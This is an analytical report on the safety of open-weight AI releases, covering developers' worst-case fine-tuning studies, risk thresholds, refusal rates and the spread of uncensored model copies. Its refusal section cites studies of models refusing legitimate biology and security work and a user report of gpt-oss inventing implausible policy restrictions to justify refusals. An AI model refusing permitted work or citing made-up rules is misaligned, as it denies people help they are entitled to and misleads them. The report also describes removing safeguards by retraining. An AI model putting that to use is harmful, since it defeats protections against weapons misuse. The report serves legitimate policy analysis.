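According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's own table shows eight, including five of the six urgent ones. The ninth is probably the remaining urgent item, which METR considers only partly addressed. OpenAI's model card says that, across all reviewers, the company acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had called urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI did best on suggestions for drawing out the model's capabilities, adopting five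 of seven. It adopted only two of six suggestions for additional tests.

The urgent item still unresolved is how OpenAI defines High. METR had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, considering test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them, explain the reasoning behind them or describe how it had registered them.

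OpenAI reports the expert scores and calls the 36.4 per cent on TroubleshootingBench an indicative threshold. But it hasn't said how many such scores a model would have to beat to count as High, or whether a very high score on one test could make up for a low one on another. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss did worse than o3, but not that both are below High. A company that keeps its threshold private could also move it when a commercially important model gets close. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so here. Publishing thresholds in advance, as METR suggests, would let outsiders check whether a company had moved them in future releases.

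The three urgent recommendations that OpenAI turned down don't appear among METR's six, so they presumably came from the other reviewers. One was to give the model several attempts in every test and keep the best. OpenAI had run partial experiments with this and expected little more from extending them. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.

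The remaining recommendation bears directly on refused users. The reviewer seems to have wanted OpenAI to score closed models with each refusal counted as zero, then see how far an open model could fill those gaps. A sensible misuser might do much the same, asking the best closed model first and taking only the refused parts to an open one. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in questions, apart from the Gryphon set, so the exercise would have revealed little. This was a fair answer, but it also means most of OpenAI's questions couldn't measure what an open release adds for someone a closed service has just refused.

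### Meta, Google and the Chinese developers

Meta did much less for Muse Glimmer. The model card, on Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page, describes no adversarial fine-tuning. Meta's framework for severe risks did not require an assessment, because Glimmer is generally less capable than the closed Muse Spark, but Meta carried one out anyway "as a matter of prudence". It ran a set of tests for chemical and biological risk and rated that risk as moderate or lower. It inferred the same rating for hacking and loss of control because Muse Spark 1.0, a stronger model, had received it for both.

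The inference about hacking is acceptable if fine-tuning adds as little to Glimmer as it did to gpt-oss, but nobody has shown that it does. In biology, Meta mainly argues that Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats because it is about level with other open models of its size and behind larger ones. Meta's figures support the comparison, but it chose Kimi K3 as the larger model, even though its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) had already given scores on the same six tests for Muse Spark 1.0. Meta rates Muse Spark 1.0 "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards.

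| Test | Muse Glimmer (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Muse Spark 1.0 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5% | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| Work with pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3% | 59.6% | 55.7% |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 37.0% | 48.0% | 49.7% |
| Biological weapons knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 86.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Chemical weapons knowledge (WMDP-Chem) | 75.2% | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 81.9% | 87.3% |

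Kimi K3 beat Muse Spark 1.0 on three of the six tests and lost on the other three. Meta's rating of Muse Spark also drew on more practical tests, so these scores don't prove that Kimi K3 would count as high risk. But they suggest that being weaker than Kimi K3 is a poor safety standard. Glimmer is probably well below the danger level, given its scores on the first three tests. The ProtocolQA figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI made the questions harder by requiring written answers instead of multiple choice.

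A worst-case test would matter far more for Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta said in August it would release. Meta reported in July that Muse Spark 1.1 was high risk in chemistry and biology without safeguards, and that Meta couldn't rule out the same for hacking. For capability tests that the finished model might refuse, Meta could use a version that had never been trained to refuse. This covers the first half of what OpenAI did, but Meta doesn't describe the second half, which was training the model to be more dangerous.

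Meta then lowered both ratings to moderate because of its safeguards, which include refusals, measures to deter persistent misusers and analysis of users' activity over long periods. Someone with the weights could train away the refusals, and the other two safeguards work only on a service that Meta controls. If Muse Spark 1.2 is as capable as 1.1, Meta would need some other reason to call an open release safe, such as having removed the dangerous knowledge from the weights. It is unclear whether Meta has tested version 1.2 against malicious fine-tuning.

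It is also unclear whether Google has done so for its newer Gemma models, or whether DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai have for theirs. No common rule requires them to. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, found large differences in safety practice among developers and no widely adopted standards. Other companies are free to ignore the precedent set by OpenAI's study, and a developer that expects a bad result has good reason to ignore it.

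### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders can test a published model without the developer's permission, but only after release. Their tests so far have been narrower than OpenAI's study. Dombrowski and colleagues published their tools so that others could measure the safety gap in newer models, but their own results are for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which are now old. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as a user would run it at home.

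The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The researchers asked each question once, without jailbreaks. They worded every request in three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and with a claim to be a researcher. As a worst case, they included two models whose safeguards had already been removed and compared them with the standard versions. They describe all their figures as lower bounds. A casual misuser might realistically download stripped copies like these, but nobody had trained these two to be better at causing harm.

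No outsider appears to have published a full malicious fine-tuning test of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, the two models that professionals turned to in the summer of 2026 after closed services refused them. Cost is one likely reason. Kimi K3 has about 24 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI tested that smaller model using its own training software and in-house biology data, with a seven-figure budget in mind. An outside team would also have to keep the maliciously fine-tuned copy secure. Government institutes are probably the only outsiders with both the money and the security to run such tests regularly, and they could start with whichever open model is strongest at the time, whether or not its developer cooperates.

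## Does one more open model add risk when similar models already exist?

If people can already download several equally capable models, releasing one more gives little extra help to someone who wants to misuse it. OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it released gpt-oss in August 2025, and it was probably right about that model. But if every developer reasons this way, many small increases in risk can add up to a level nobody would have approved in one step. Developers usually guard against this by limiting absolute risk, the total risk a model poses regardless of what else is available. A developer that keeps to such a limit can't offer refused users a model that exceeds it. By late 2026, the open models already available may have passed the limit Meta set for itself.

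### Comparing a release with what people can already download

OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues say they weighed marginal risk more heavily than OpenAI had before because there is no useful remedy after release. The same fact could support the opposite conclusion, since a model's total danger matters more if nobody can withdraw it. But it still makes sense to compare a new model with existing ones, because in August 2025 a misuser who couldn't get gpt-oss could have downloaded DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2.

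The argument is strongest when many similar models already exist. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without two American releases that October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Removing any one of those models would hardly inconvenience a misuser.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary published the month gpt-oss came out, goes further, finding little evidence that open models were materially increasing catastrophic risk. Its reasons include that even the best models offered bad actors only negligible advantages, and that other safeguards, such as controls on the materials needed for weapons, still work.

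The first reason has become less convincing. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working exploits without human guidance. The second reason still matters in biology, where an attacker needs physical materials, but it matters much less in hacking.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, was more cautious in using marginal risk to assess its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations and did a fine-tuning study to find the worst case. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what open models already posed. However, its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls such a finding "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether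 Inkling might make an existing harmful capability easier to use, for example because it is easier to run or customise.

Ease of use matters because people with modest hardware can run fewer open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models that fit on different machines, using a combined benchmark score from the firm Artificial Analysis. The best model that runs on one server was ten points below the top score, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip was 23 points below. A new single-chip model could therefore be far weaker than Kimi K3 and still be the best model a misuser with one chip can run privately. The misuser could rent Kimi K3 instead, but then the hosting company could see the requests. A fair test of marginal risk would compare a new model with others that need similar hardware, as well as with the best open models.

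### How small additions accumulate

Wallace and colleagues concede that assessing each release's marginal risk isn't enough on its own. They warn that a series of open releases could push the frontier to High capability or beyond even if no single release is a clear jump.

Suppose the best open model scores 100 on some measure of dangerous capability, and each of the next ten releases beats the best before it by 3 per cent. The tenth then scores:

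100 × 1.03^10 ≈ 134

Each of ten successive developers can truthfully report an improvement of 3 per cent over the existing models, but together they raise the best available score by about 34 per cent. If the first comparison started from a score of 100 and serious danger began at 125, the seventh release would score 123 and the eighth 127. The eighth developer would pass the danger threshold with the same 3 per cent improvement as everyone else, and might not even detect that improvement, since some of OpenAI's test scores for gpt-oss had margins of error several points wide. Because published weights stay available, every release permanently raises the baseline for the next comparison.

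A developer could reply that its own restraint would only delay the sequence, because if the fourth developer holds back, the fifth will probably release an equally good model soon afterwards. That is a fair point about one developer acting alone, but if all ten accept it, none of them ever has a reason to stop.

The example also overstates the effect of an ordinary release. A new model raises the top of the pool only if it beats the best model already there, and a developer could publish models just behind the leaders for years without doing so. This suits a cautious developer, but it weakens the strategy of drawing refused users to safer models, because professionals have less reason to switch to a model that is no better than the best one already available.

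### Limits on absolute risk

The usual remedy is to compare each release with a fixed level of danger. In the example, a limit of 120 would block the seventh release no matter how little it improved on the sixth.

The limit only works if it is fixed. OpenAI's High level in biology depends on whether a model gives novices help they couldn't otherwise get, and it's unclear whether help from other open models counts as already available. If it does, the threshold rises as those models improve, and the same drift can happen again.

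Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* addresses this more explicitly. Its rules for catastrophic risk cover an outcome only if people couldn't bring it about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Under that wording, Meta can't dismiss a biological threat on the grounds that Kimi K3, another general-purpose AI model, already makes it possible.

Meta sorts models into three levels before it applies safeguards:

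- A model is moderate or lower if it couldn't substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has defined. Meta may deploy it without safeguards against those scenarios.
- A model is high if deploying it could substantially contribute to at least one of them. Meta may deploy it only with tested safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate.
- A model is critical if developing it further could make such a contribution, or if deploying it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk.

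The word "uniquely" brings back some marginal reasoning at the top level, because a model can't uniquely enable something that another model already enables. The middle level, which matters most for open releases, is absolute, so it applies regardless of what other models can do.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) commits Meta to the same standards for open, closed and controlled-access releases. These standards are harder for an open release to meet, because Meta can't count account monitoring or product filters among the safeguards that reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, so a model that qualifies for closed release could fail to qualify for open release.

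Some refused users want exactly the capability that the limit rules out. For example, a virologist may need expert help with a dangerous pathogen, or a security tester may need a new exploit. The developer could serve them only by breaking its own rules. Others want ordinary help that looks dangerous, like the log analysis that Hugging Face needed, and a model below the limit could be good enough for that.

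But a limit applies to the whole model, so people in the second group can still lose access because of a danger in another field. In April 2026 Meta rated Muse Spark's risk as high for chemistry and biology but moderate or lower for hacking. Withholding the weights because of the first rating would also have denied them to security teams that don't work on biology. Removing dangerous biology knowledge from the weights would help, if developers can make the removal last.

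### What Meta did with Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as the closed model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model would contribute to chemical or biological attacks, but its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judges the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI with safeguards in place. The risk without safeguards gave Meta a safety reason to keep the weights private, though it may also have had commercial reasons.

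For three tests of the hardest steps in making or using such weapons, the report compares Muse Spark with unnamed open models:

| Test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

One open model scored higher than Muse Spark on biological threats and matched it on carrying out an attack. On marginal risk alone, Meta could have argued in April that publishing Muse Spark would add little biological risk. It rated the model high anyway, because an absolute limit applies regardless of what other models can do. The case for release was weaker on chemical threats, where Muse Spark scored 13 points above the best open model shown.

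On 10 August Meta promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan described as the company's most advanced model on the market. Three weeks later Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open that model's weights too (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Meta released the promised weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, which is version 1.2 of Muse Spark (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). By then it had also launched a much stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. Meta wants to keep that model proprietary, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). A year earlier, AI Frontiers had described this pattern as an unspoken consensus to publish models behind the frontier and keep the most advanced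 ones closed.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives two safety grounds for the release. Meta had given the model additional safety training because its weights would be public, and the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would follow soon, so people could download the weights before they could read the full report.

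According to a model card passage that Lambert quotes, the extra training was meant to make the model harder to misuse when it runs without outside filters. Some observers suspected that the training had damaged the model. Lambert thinks it more likely lowered the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point, which is a small loss if the training deters casual misusers.

This argument is much weaker as an answer to the absolute limit. Version 1.2 is unlikely to contain less knowledge of chemistry and biology than its high-rated predecessors unless Meta removed some. If Meta removed nothing, the release met the threshold only because Meta counted refusals as a safeguard, though a skilled team can train those away. Meta didn't explain in the announcement how it dealt with this. PyTorch published tools for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open on the day it came out. These tools help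 honest developers, but they also make any retraining easier. The licence includes an acceptable-use policy, but Meta cannot see whether someone running the model at home follows it.

Meta has a better case on marginal risk. Lambert places Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so it probably doesn't exceed what open models can already do. It may still give people who want to run a strong model privately an option they lacked. Meta advertises it as the first model of its class to run on a desktop, using two Apple Mac Studios, whereas Kimi K3 has more than three times as many parameters.

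### How far the open pool has moved since gpt-oss

In late 2026, a developer repeating OpenAI's comparison with the best open models would use Kimi K3, released on 16 July, and GLM-5.3, released on 18 August. Both are already ahead of GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face's defenders relied on in July.

On 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla. The best open model was three points behind the leader. The research group Epoch AI, which uses a different index, put the gap at five points. The average gap was eight points, or about four months. At the same rate, five points would be about two and a half months.

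Mozilla also estimated the lag from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models, this length doubled every 5.5 months, and open models were about 4.4 months behind. A closed model could therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as an open model could at the same date (2^(4.4/5.5)). The length doubled faster for open models, every 3.9 months.

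How far open models lag behind closed ones varies by task. On a test of work in a computer terminal, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. On a harder software engineering test, Kimi K3 scored 81.2 to Fable 5's 86.6, and it was further behind on professional knowledge work. The gap also changes with each release. By mid-October, Meta had launched Muse Wonder, and Lambert was asking why the makers of Kimi and GLM had released nothing new since the summer.

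These changes make the release of gpt-oss itself look safer. Someone with enough hardware can now choose much stronger models, so gpt-oss adds less to what is available than it did in August 2025. It has probably kept more of its value to misusers who have only a laptop or a single chip, though they can also choose newer small models such as Muse Glimmer.

OpenAI's judgement is now a less reassuring precedent for new releases, though, because being no more dangerous than existing open models is no longer good evidence that a model is below an absolute limit. In 2025 the marginal and absolute tests gave the same result, since OpenAI found gpt-oss both close to its open rivals and below the company's High threshold. Today a developer could show that its model is no more dangerous than Kimi K3, yet that model might still exceed an absolute limit, because Kimi K3's chemistry and biology scores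 are about level with those of the high-rated Muse Spark 1.0.

The short lag also reduces what a developer achieves by withholding a model. Kimi K3 came out about three months after Muse Spark, so keeping Muse Spark closed delayed the spread of its general level of biological knowledge by a few months at most. That delay may still help if defenders use it. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model too risky to publish today can become less risky as defences improve, and it would widen access in stages as the evidence allows. Those stages may come too slowly for refused users, since an unrestricted model of similar strength could appear first.

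Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace. A developer could then no longer stay below it by publishing only its smaller models. It would have to remove specific knowledge, find safeguards that survive retraining or stop publishing. The team also called for more investment in protecting society against biological and cyber threats, which would help no matter which model an attacker used.

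### Misuse of gpt-oss since its release

The best-known case involving gpt-oss is a research demonstration. In August 2025, within weeks of the release, the security company ESET reported finding ransomware, which it called PromptLock, that used gpt-oss-20b to write its code as it ran. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it as a prototype for a study.

PromptLock showed that malware could use a small, free model, in this case gpt-oss, without going through any AI company's service. It is weak evidence that gpt-oss increased the danger, because another open model of similar size could probably have done the same thing. To show that gpt-oss added harm, an investigator would need a real attack in which it did something that other open models of the time could not.

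Such evidence would be hard to find. OpenAI can't see private use of gpt-oss, and investigators learn which model an attacker used only if the attacker leaves traces of it. Even if few attacks with gpt-oss are known, criminals may be using it more often than that.

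## Do refused users choose the safety-tuned model?

By May 2026, Hugging Face had recorded about 106 million downloads of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, so safety-tuned American models can clearly become popular. But there is little sign that refused users account for that popularity. People who like the models mostly praise their licence, test scores and modest hardware requirements, and the open models with the most traffic are Chinese. All the evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to have published data tracking what people use after a service refuses them.

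### What people use

The best public figures on model use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models and publishes how many tokens each one handles. In August 2026, eight of its top ten models by token volume were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google, which had ranked first by number of requests for 51 weeks. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) notes that a month earlier, Chinese models had taken all top five places by tokens for the first time.

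These rankings count tokens, so one company running coding agents can outweigh thousands of people who each ask a question. They leave out anyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, and anyone who runs a model on their own machine. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, notes that people self-host small models more than larger ones, so much of that use is missing from OpenRouter's data. Determined misusers are probably the least visible in this data, since they have the most reason to avoid an intermediary.

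Traffic figures don't show why people choose a model, but researchers can ask them in a survey. In May 2026 Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that half used both open and closed models, 29 per cent used only open ones and 21 per cent used only closed ones. So developers who take up an open model often add it to a closed one instead of switching. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The ‘dangerous’ AI models are the ones saving us* claims that coders are "increasingly ditching" frontier models for open ones without guardrails, but in its leading example, the Hugging Face breach, the defenders used a model that has some guardrails.

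According to Mozilla, cost and privacy were the developers' top reasons for choosing a model. Their most common difficulties with open models were infrastructure costs (27 per cent), security, privacy or compliance (26 per cent) and maintenance (24 per cent). Only 17 per cent said performance wasn't good enough. The published list of difficulties doesn't include refusals, so the survey can't show how much they matter. The survey also covered people building products, who would rarely include someone who wanted a single answer from a chatbot and didn't get it.

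### How widely people use gpt-oss

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By 23 May 2026, the smaller gpt-oss model had 68.3 million downloads and the larger one had 37.8 million. Each was the most downloaded model in its size class, and the larger had about six times as many downloads as the second in its class. It also had more than DeepSeek R1, the most downloaded of the much bigger models, which had 24.8 million.

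Curiosity at launch doesn't explain gpt-oss's high downloads, which lasted for months. Lambert and Brand compare a model's downloads at a given age with the tenth-highest figure for models of similar size at the same age. The larger gpt-oss model had 19 times that figure after a week and 20 times after six months. MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese model in the same size class, fell from about 4 times that figure after a week to below it after three months.

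Download counts are only a rough measure of use, because any request for a model's files counts as a download. Automated tests may fetch the same model every day, while a company that copies it once and serves a million customers counts once. Downloads also seem to have slowed. In mid-June 2026, Hugging Face showed 4.87 million recent downloads for the smaller gpt-oss model, compared with an average of about 7 million a month since its release.

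Traffic to OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on OpenRouter has grown. They handled 1.65 trillion tokens there by the end of November 2025, or roughly 14 billion a day since their release. In late July 2026 the larger gpt-oss model alone handled 71.3 billion a day, according to *Yeltsin in the AI Aisle*, by the investor Tunguz. That was 36 per cent of the volume of Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer closed model, but only a seventh of GLM-5.2's 495 billion. This is a strong result for a model almost a year old in a market where leaders often last a few months.

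The explanations people give for the adoption of OpenAI's open-weight models have little to do with safety. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, praised the licence and OpenAI's claims that the models came close to its paid ones on modest hardware. According to notes from the podcast PodRocket, any model with good enough benchmark scores, an American developer and a truly permissive licence will be widely adopted. Users whom closed services have never refused would care about all of these qualities.

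### Where did its users come from?

gpt-oss could have drawn its users from less safeguarded open models, from closed services, or from people who would otherwise have used no model for the task. Comparing OpenRouter traffic before and after the release on 5 August 2025 ought to help.

If many users had come to gpt-oss from closed services, open models' share of traffic should have jumped in August and stayed up. Aubakirova and colleagues describe fairly steady growth to about a third of all tokens by late 2025, with jumps that coincide with major open releases and last beyond the first weeks. But Tunguz (2025), also using OpenRouter's data, reports a stable 22 to 25 per cent, apart from a brief rise to 35 per cent in mid-2025. Tunguz attributes that rise to Chinese models. Neither account isolates an effect of gpt-oss, which would be hard because Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Coder had come out a few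 weeks earlier and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss.

Programming offers a better hint of diversion. In mid-2025, Chinese models handled most of the coding work that went to open models. By the last quarter, models from elsewhere, including gpt-oss, had taken more than half of it, though their share then fell. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if gpt-oss had drawn coders away from Qwen. But Aubakirova and colleagues warn that these are shares of a growing total, so the Chinese models may not have lost any users. Most of the coders were also presumably doing ordinary work, so even if they did switch from Qwen to gpt-oss, its extra safeguards would prevent little misuse.

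Downloads show no turning point in August either. Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, days before the release, and their lead grew from 23 million to 428 million by March 2026. Their share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter reached 72.7 per cent in January 2026, counting only each month's ten most used open models. Developers also keep building on Chinese models. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, with 180 to 210 more appearing every day, according to an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research. The shift towards Chinese models continued after gpt-oss was released, though gpt-oss may have slowed it.

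The clearest movement away from closed services was in roleplay, where gpt-oss was badly placed to benefit. Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay, which they define to include adult content and games, made up about 52 per cent of open-model use. In May 2025 closed models handled about 70 per cent of roleplay traffic, Western open models 22 per cent and Chinese open models 8 per cent. By the autumn the closed share had fallen to 42 per cent and the Western open share had risen to 43 per cent.

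They suggest that lighter content filters are part of the attraction. That is plausible, but they couldn't read any of the conversations. They relied on a program that sorted a sample of about 0.25 per cent of requests by topic, and it couldn't detect whether a closed model had refused the user first. If filters do explain the change, the result is still mixed for the safety-tuned strategy. People who wanted fewer restrictions were willing to use Western models, so they weren't choosing open models because they were Chinese. They were presumably looking for a model that would go along with their requests, and a model trained to OpenAI's usual standards often won't.

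### A model that refuses the same requests

A refused user has a reason to switch to the safety-tuned open model only if it will answer, so the strategy can work only if the closed service refuses some requests that the open model can safely answer.

Closed services certainly refuse some users who could then choose a safety-tuned open-weight model. Three studies measured refusals of the kind of work professionals do. *RefusalBench* (2026) used prompts about biological research, *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen genetic sequences for danger, and *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned competition in defending computer networks.

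| Study | Closed or unspecified models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| *RefusalBench* | Claude Opus 4.7: 97.2%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 80.6%; Amazon Nova Pro: 0.6% | Mistral Large 3: 0.6%; DeepSeek R1: 0% |
| *BioFirewall* | Claude Sonnet 5: 47%; Claude Opus 4.8: 44.5%; Claude Haiku 4.5: 0% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 0%; Qwen3-Next: 0% |
| *Defensive Refusal Bias* | "Safety-focused" model: 19.5%; "frontier" model: 10.2% | "Open-source" model: 6.6% |

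Some of these refusals were correct, since the biology tests included some sensitive material. But Opus 4.7 also refused 91.7 per cent of the prompts that *RefusalBench* classed as benign, and Sonnet 5 refused to screen 37 of 100 harmless sequences. In the security competition, every request was legitimate. Prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 2.7 times as often as equivalent prompts without them, and stating that the work was authorised didn't remove the effect.

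Some closed models refused almost nothing. A biologist whom Opus turns away could try Amazon's Nova Pro, or Anthropic's smaller Haiku, without downloading anything. Refusals also depend on how a request is worded. With one of the alternative framings in *RefusalBench*, Nova Pro's refusals rose from 0.6 to 86.7 per cent and DeepSeek R1's from zero to 31.1 per cent. Refused users therefore have options besides open models, so the strategy's first premise, that they will turn to open weights, is a little weaker for biologists than the Hugging Face case suggests.

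It is less clear how gpt-oss compares on requests like these. The best measurement of its refusal rate comes from a competitor, the American company Reflection, which released its own safety-tuned open model, Beam, in November 2026. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b refused 4.3 per cent of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra refused 2.7 per cent and Beam 2.3 per cent. Most everyday prompts are harmless, so a gap of two points would annoy some customers but is weak evidence of how the models handle requests about virology or malware. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss refused the long-form questions on biological weapons but none of the hacking exercises, so it is probably more useful to a refused security tester than to a refused virologist.

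One early user who had tried both models wrote, in a reply to thezvi's review, that gpt-oss refused too often and sometimes invented implausible policy restrictions to justify its refusals. The user found its ignorance just as off-putting. When asked who the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was, gpt-oss-120b described a board game reviewer, while a Qwen model got the main facts right. The review cautioned that many people had set the models up wrongly, which may have made them look worse than they were. But a professional comparing models to download in August 2025 would have found a Qwen model that had broader general knowledge than gpt-oss and matched it on the benchmarks where gpt-oss did best.

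So far, models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, though developers could in principle train a model to refuse only the dangerous ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.836 between how well models refuse harmful prompts and how often they refuse harmless prompts that resemble them. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.) The refusal rate for the harmless prompts ranged from 16.3 per cent for those touching on hate and discrimination to 2.5 per cent for those touching on unethical behaviour.

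Reflection reports that Beam, a recent attempt at a better balance, refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. If a closed service had refused 80 legitimate requests and 20 harmful ones (invented numbers), Beam would, at those rates, answer about 65 of the legitimate requests and 2 of the harmful ones. That would be an excellent result for the strategy.

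The actual result would probably be worse. Reflection measured those rates on its own test requests, whereas these 100 would all be requests that another model had already refused. If safety-trained models react to the same alarming words, as the security study suggests, Beam would refuse many of the same 80. A useful test would be to collect legitimate requests that Opus or GPT refuses and run them through gpt-oss, Beam, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. This would be cheap and would measure the benefit to refused professionals far more directly than download counts do.

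### Copies with the refusals removed

A user can also choose the safety-tuned model and remove its safeguards, usually by downloading a copy that somebody else has already modified. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) looked for such copies published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models with their refusals deliberately removed, plus 8,164 compressed versions of them that are easier to run at home.

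About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, when a tool that automates the work arrived. Over the next four and a half months, the rate was about 338 a month. The number of people or groups producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Deleting the originals would achieve little, because other accounts hold copies. One prolific redistributor's account is no longer on Hugging Face, but further copies of its 936 models still circulate.

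*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different method for an earlier count and found 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million downloads in total. Downloads were spread very unevenly, with only about 8 per cent of the models having more than 10,000, and automated downloads inflate these figures as they do those for gpt-oss. Even so, models without refusals are clearly no longer of interest only to specialists.

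About two in five of these modified copies probably began as American releases with safety training, which is awkward for the safety-tuned strategy. 10a Labs traced 57 per cent of the copies to Western originals and 38 per cent to Chinese ones. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma accounted for 69 per cent of the Western copies whose base model was identifiable. gpt-oss can't be a large part of the total, because all the families other than Llama, Gemma and Mistral together made up 16 per cent of the Western copies.

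The Chinese share of new modified models rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed close to half. 10a Labs thinks this reflects availability more than preference, because people strip the safety training from whichever models are popular. If so, a developer who makes a safety-tuned model popular should expect stripped copies of it to become popular too.

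How people use the copies is harder to establish. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use uncensored models, and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious (built for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware). The rest could be used for good or bad purposes. A language model classified the applications and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement, so the quarter is a rough figure.

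The number of these applications released each month rose from about 30 in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The acceleration began months before the new tool multiplied the supply of models, and it coincided with the growth of Ollama, a program that installs a model with one command. People seem to use the uncensored model that is easiest to install. Safe defaults could take advantage of this preference for convenience, but only while the safeguarded version is easier to get, and Ollama made at least one uncensored family just as easy to get.

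### The restrictions of June 2026

In mid-June 2026 the US government blocked distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a day later Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Fable 5 returned on 30 June. So for about two weeks, people lost access to a leading closed model for reasons unrelated to what they had asked it. If they moved to open models, traffic to those models should have risen above its trend when Fable 5 disappeared and fallen back at least partly when it returned.

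However, open models were already gaining market share quickly before the restrictions. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), a compilation of OpenRouter's daily figures for the ten largest labs, shows closed models leading 60–40 in March and open models leading 60–40 by mid-June. Most of that reversal must have happened before the restrictions. Total use of both kinds grew over the period, so much of the open models' gain was traffic that closed models had never had.

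GLM-5.2's downloads don't fit a rush during the ban either. *AI Trends 2026-07* (2026) reported 362,300 downloads on 10 July, ten days after Fable came back, and the model's listing later showed 2.77 million, so most of the growth came after Fable's return. Publicity from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July may have caused it. However, download counts leave out people who rented GLM-5.2 from a hosting company. Most of Fable's customers would have had to rent it to replace Fable at short notice, since few of them own the hardware to run a model that size.

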